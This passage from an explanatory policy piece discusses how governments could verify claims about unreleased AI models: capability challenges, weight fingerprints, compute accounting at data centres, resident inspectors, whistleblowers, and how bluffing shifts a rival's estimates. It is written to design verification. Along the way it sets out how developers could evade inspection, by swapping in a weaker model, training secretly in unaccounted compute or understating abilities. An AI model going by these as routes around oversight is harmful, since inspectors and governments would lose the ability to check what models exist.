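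It would also help to tell each recipient who else is getting the notice and how much they are being told. Some governments will object to their place on the list, but they will be able to do so before the announcement, while the sender can still change its mind.

### Checking a claim about a hidden model

Outside testers can confirm that a model has an ability by watching the model use it. They may not need access to the model themselves. For example, a suspicious government could hide flaws in 50 programs, send them to the developer, and ask it to locate the flaws within an hour. Human experts would struggle to find every flaw in that time, so correct answers would be good evidence that the developer had a capable system, though not proof that it was the system described in the notice.

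Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving that it has one. Testers may not find the right way to bring the ability out, and a dishonest developer could give them a weaker version of the model. A digital fingerprint would help against a swap. This is a short code calculated from the file of weights, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. If the notice includes the fingerprint, testers working on the developer's computers can confirm that they have the right file. The developer would have to send a new fingerprint after each update, and testers can't learn anything about other models from it.

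Nobody can currently prove that no other model exists. Barnett explains that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and no one has found a way to verify that a developer has deleted them all. A model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but run on a single cluster of a few. An inspector is therefore much more likely to notice the training than to find the finished model.

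#### Monitoring the chips

Barnett notes that a few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors could compare the amount of computing a data centre has done with the training runs its owner has declared. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Together they do about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day, and could train a model at California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. If inspectors could account for 90% of a year's computing, the missing 10% would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough to train a secret model above the threshold.

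Monitoring would have to be very thorough to rule out a hidden model. Barnett says that methods for distinguishing training from ordinary use need to advance beyond prototypes and be able to withstand attacks by states. Governments may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, and smuggled chips may not appear in any records. Satellite images, electricity supplies and sales records could help to show, without anyone going inside, whether chips have gone to undeclared sites, but they could not show what a model can do.

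#### People inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can check its records to see when staff began using a model, and can ask what a large unexplained block of computing was for. Barnett suggests that governments could go further than OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators by using resident inspectors, like those the US nuclear regulator keeps at power plants. He also suggests interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. He notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government might have trouble recruiting them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

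An honest evaluator may still not convince a foreign government. Beijing would have to trust an American who may be working for pay from an American company and may have promised it not to share their findings with outsiders. Lee and Hedlin want an industry body or government agency to choose and pay auditors. Auditors would then be more independent of the company, which should reassure Britain, but Beijing might worry just as much about whether they were independent of Washington.

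The United States and China would each be more convinced if they could send their own inspectors to the other's AI developers. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. He does not expect today's leaders to accept the same for AI unless they come to believe it is necessary to avoid a catastrophe. A government might therefore start by exchanging information that is useful even if the other side can check only part of it.

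### Trading information with a rival

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI development in case they later decide it has become too dangerous. As one step, he proposes that the United States and China exchange information such as the locations of major AI data centres and updates on internal capabilities. He thinks this would help prepare for verification and help each country assess whether the other was getting close to building a catastrophically dangerous system. Governments that don't want to restrain AI could still use such an exchange for advance notice, since the updates would cover models before their release.

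Other governments can use satellites to confirm where a large data centre is, but they mostly have to trust a report about an unreleased model. Accurate reports about data centres give a rival only a little more reason to believe reports about models, because lies about data centres are much easier to catch. Disclosing the locations could also help an adversary choose targets, although foreign intelligence agencies probably already know about most of the large sites.

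#### Bluffing

A notice can also be false because the sender exaggerates. A company might overstate what its model can do to impress investors, and a government might do so to deter an attack or get better terms in a negotiation. Critics suspected Anthropic of seeking publicity when it launched Mythos Preview. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when he had only a handful that could reach the United States. Many Americans believed their country had fallen behind, and the United States went on to build far more missiles than the Soviet Union then had.

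Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has a model that can break into company networks. Suppose also that a rival with such a model would always announce it, and a rival without one would bluff 60% of the time. An announcement would then raise the government's estimate only from 50% to about 63%. If a test catches 80% of bluffs and the announcement passes, the estimate rises to about 89%. A rival that expects a test also has less reason to bluff.

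Tests are less useful against a developer that understates what its model can do than against one that exaggerates, which can be challenged to give a demonstration. A developer that describes a powerful model as a routine upgrade has made no claim to demonstrate, and if testers later discover the hidden ability, the developer can say it overlooked it. An evaluator inside the company could look for dated test records showing when the developer found the ability. Records that it was found in March but not reported until June would be much stronger evidence of deceit than the ability alone.
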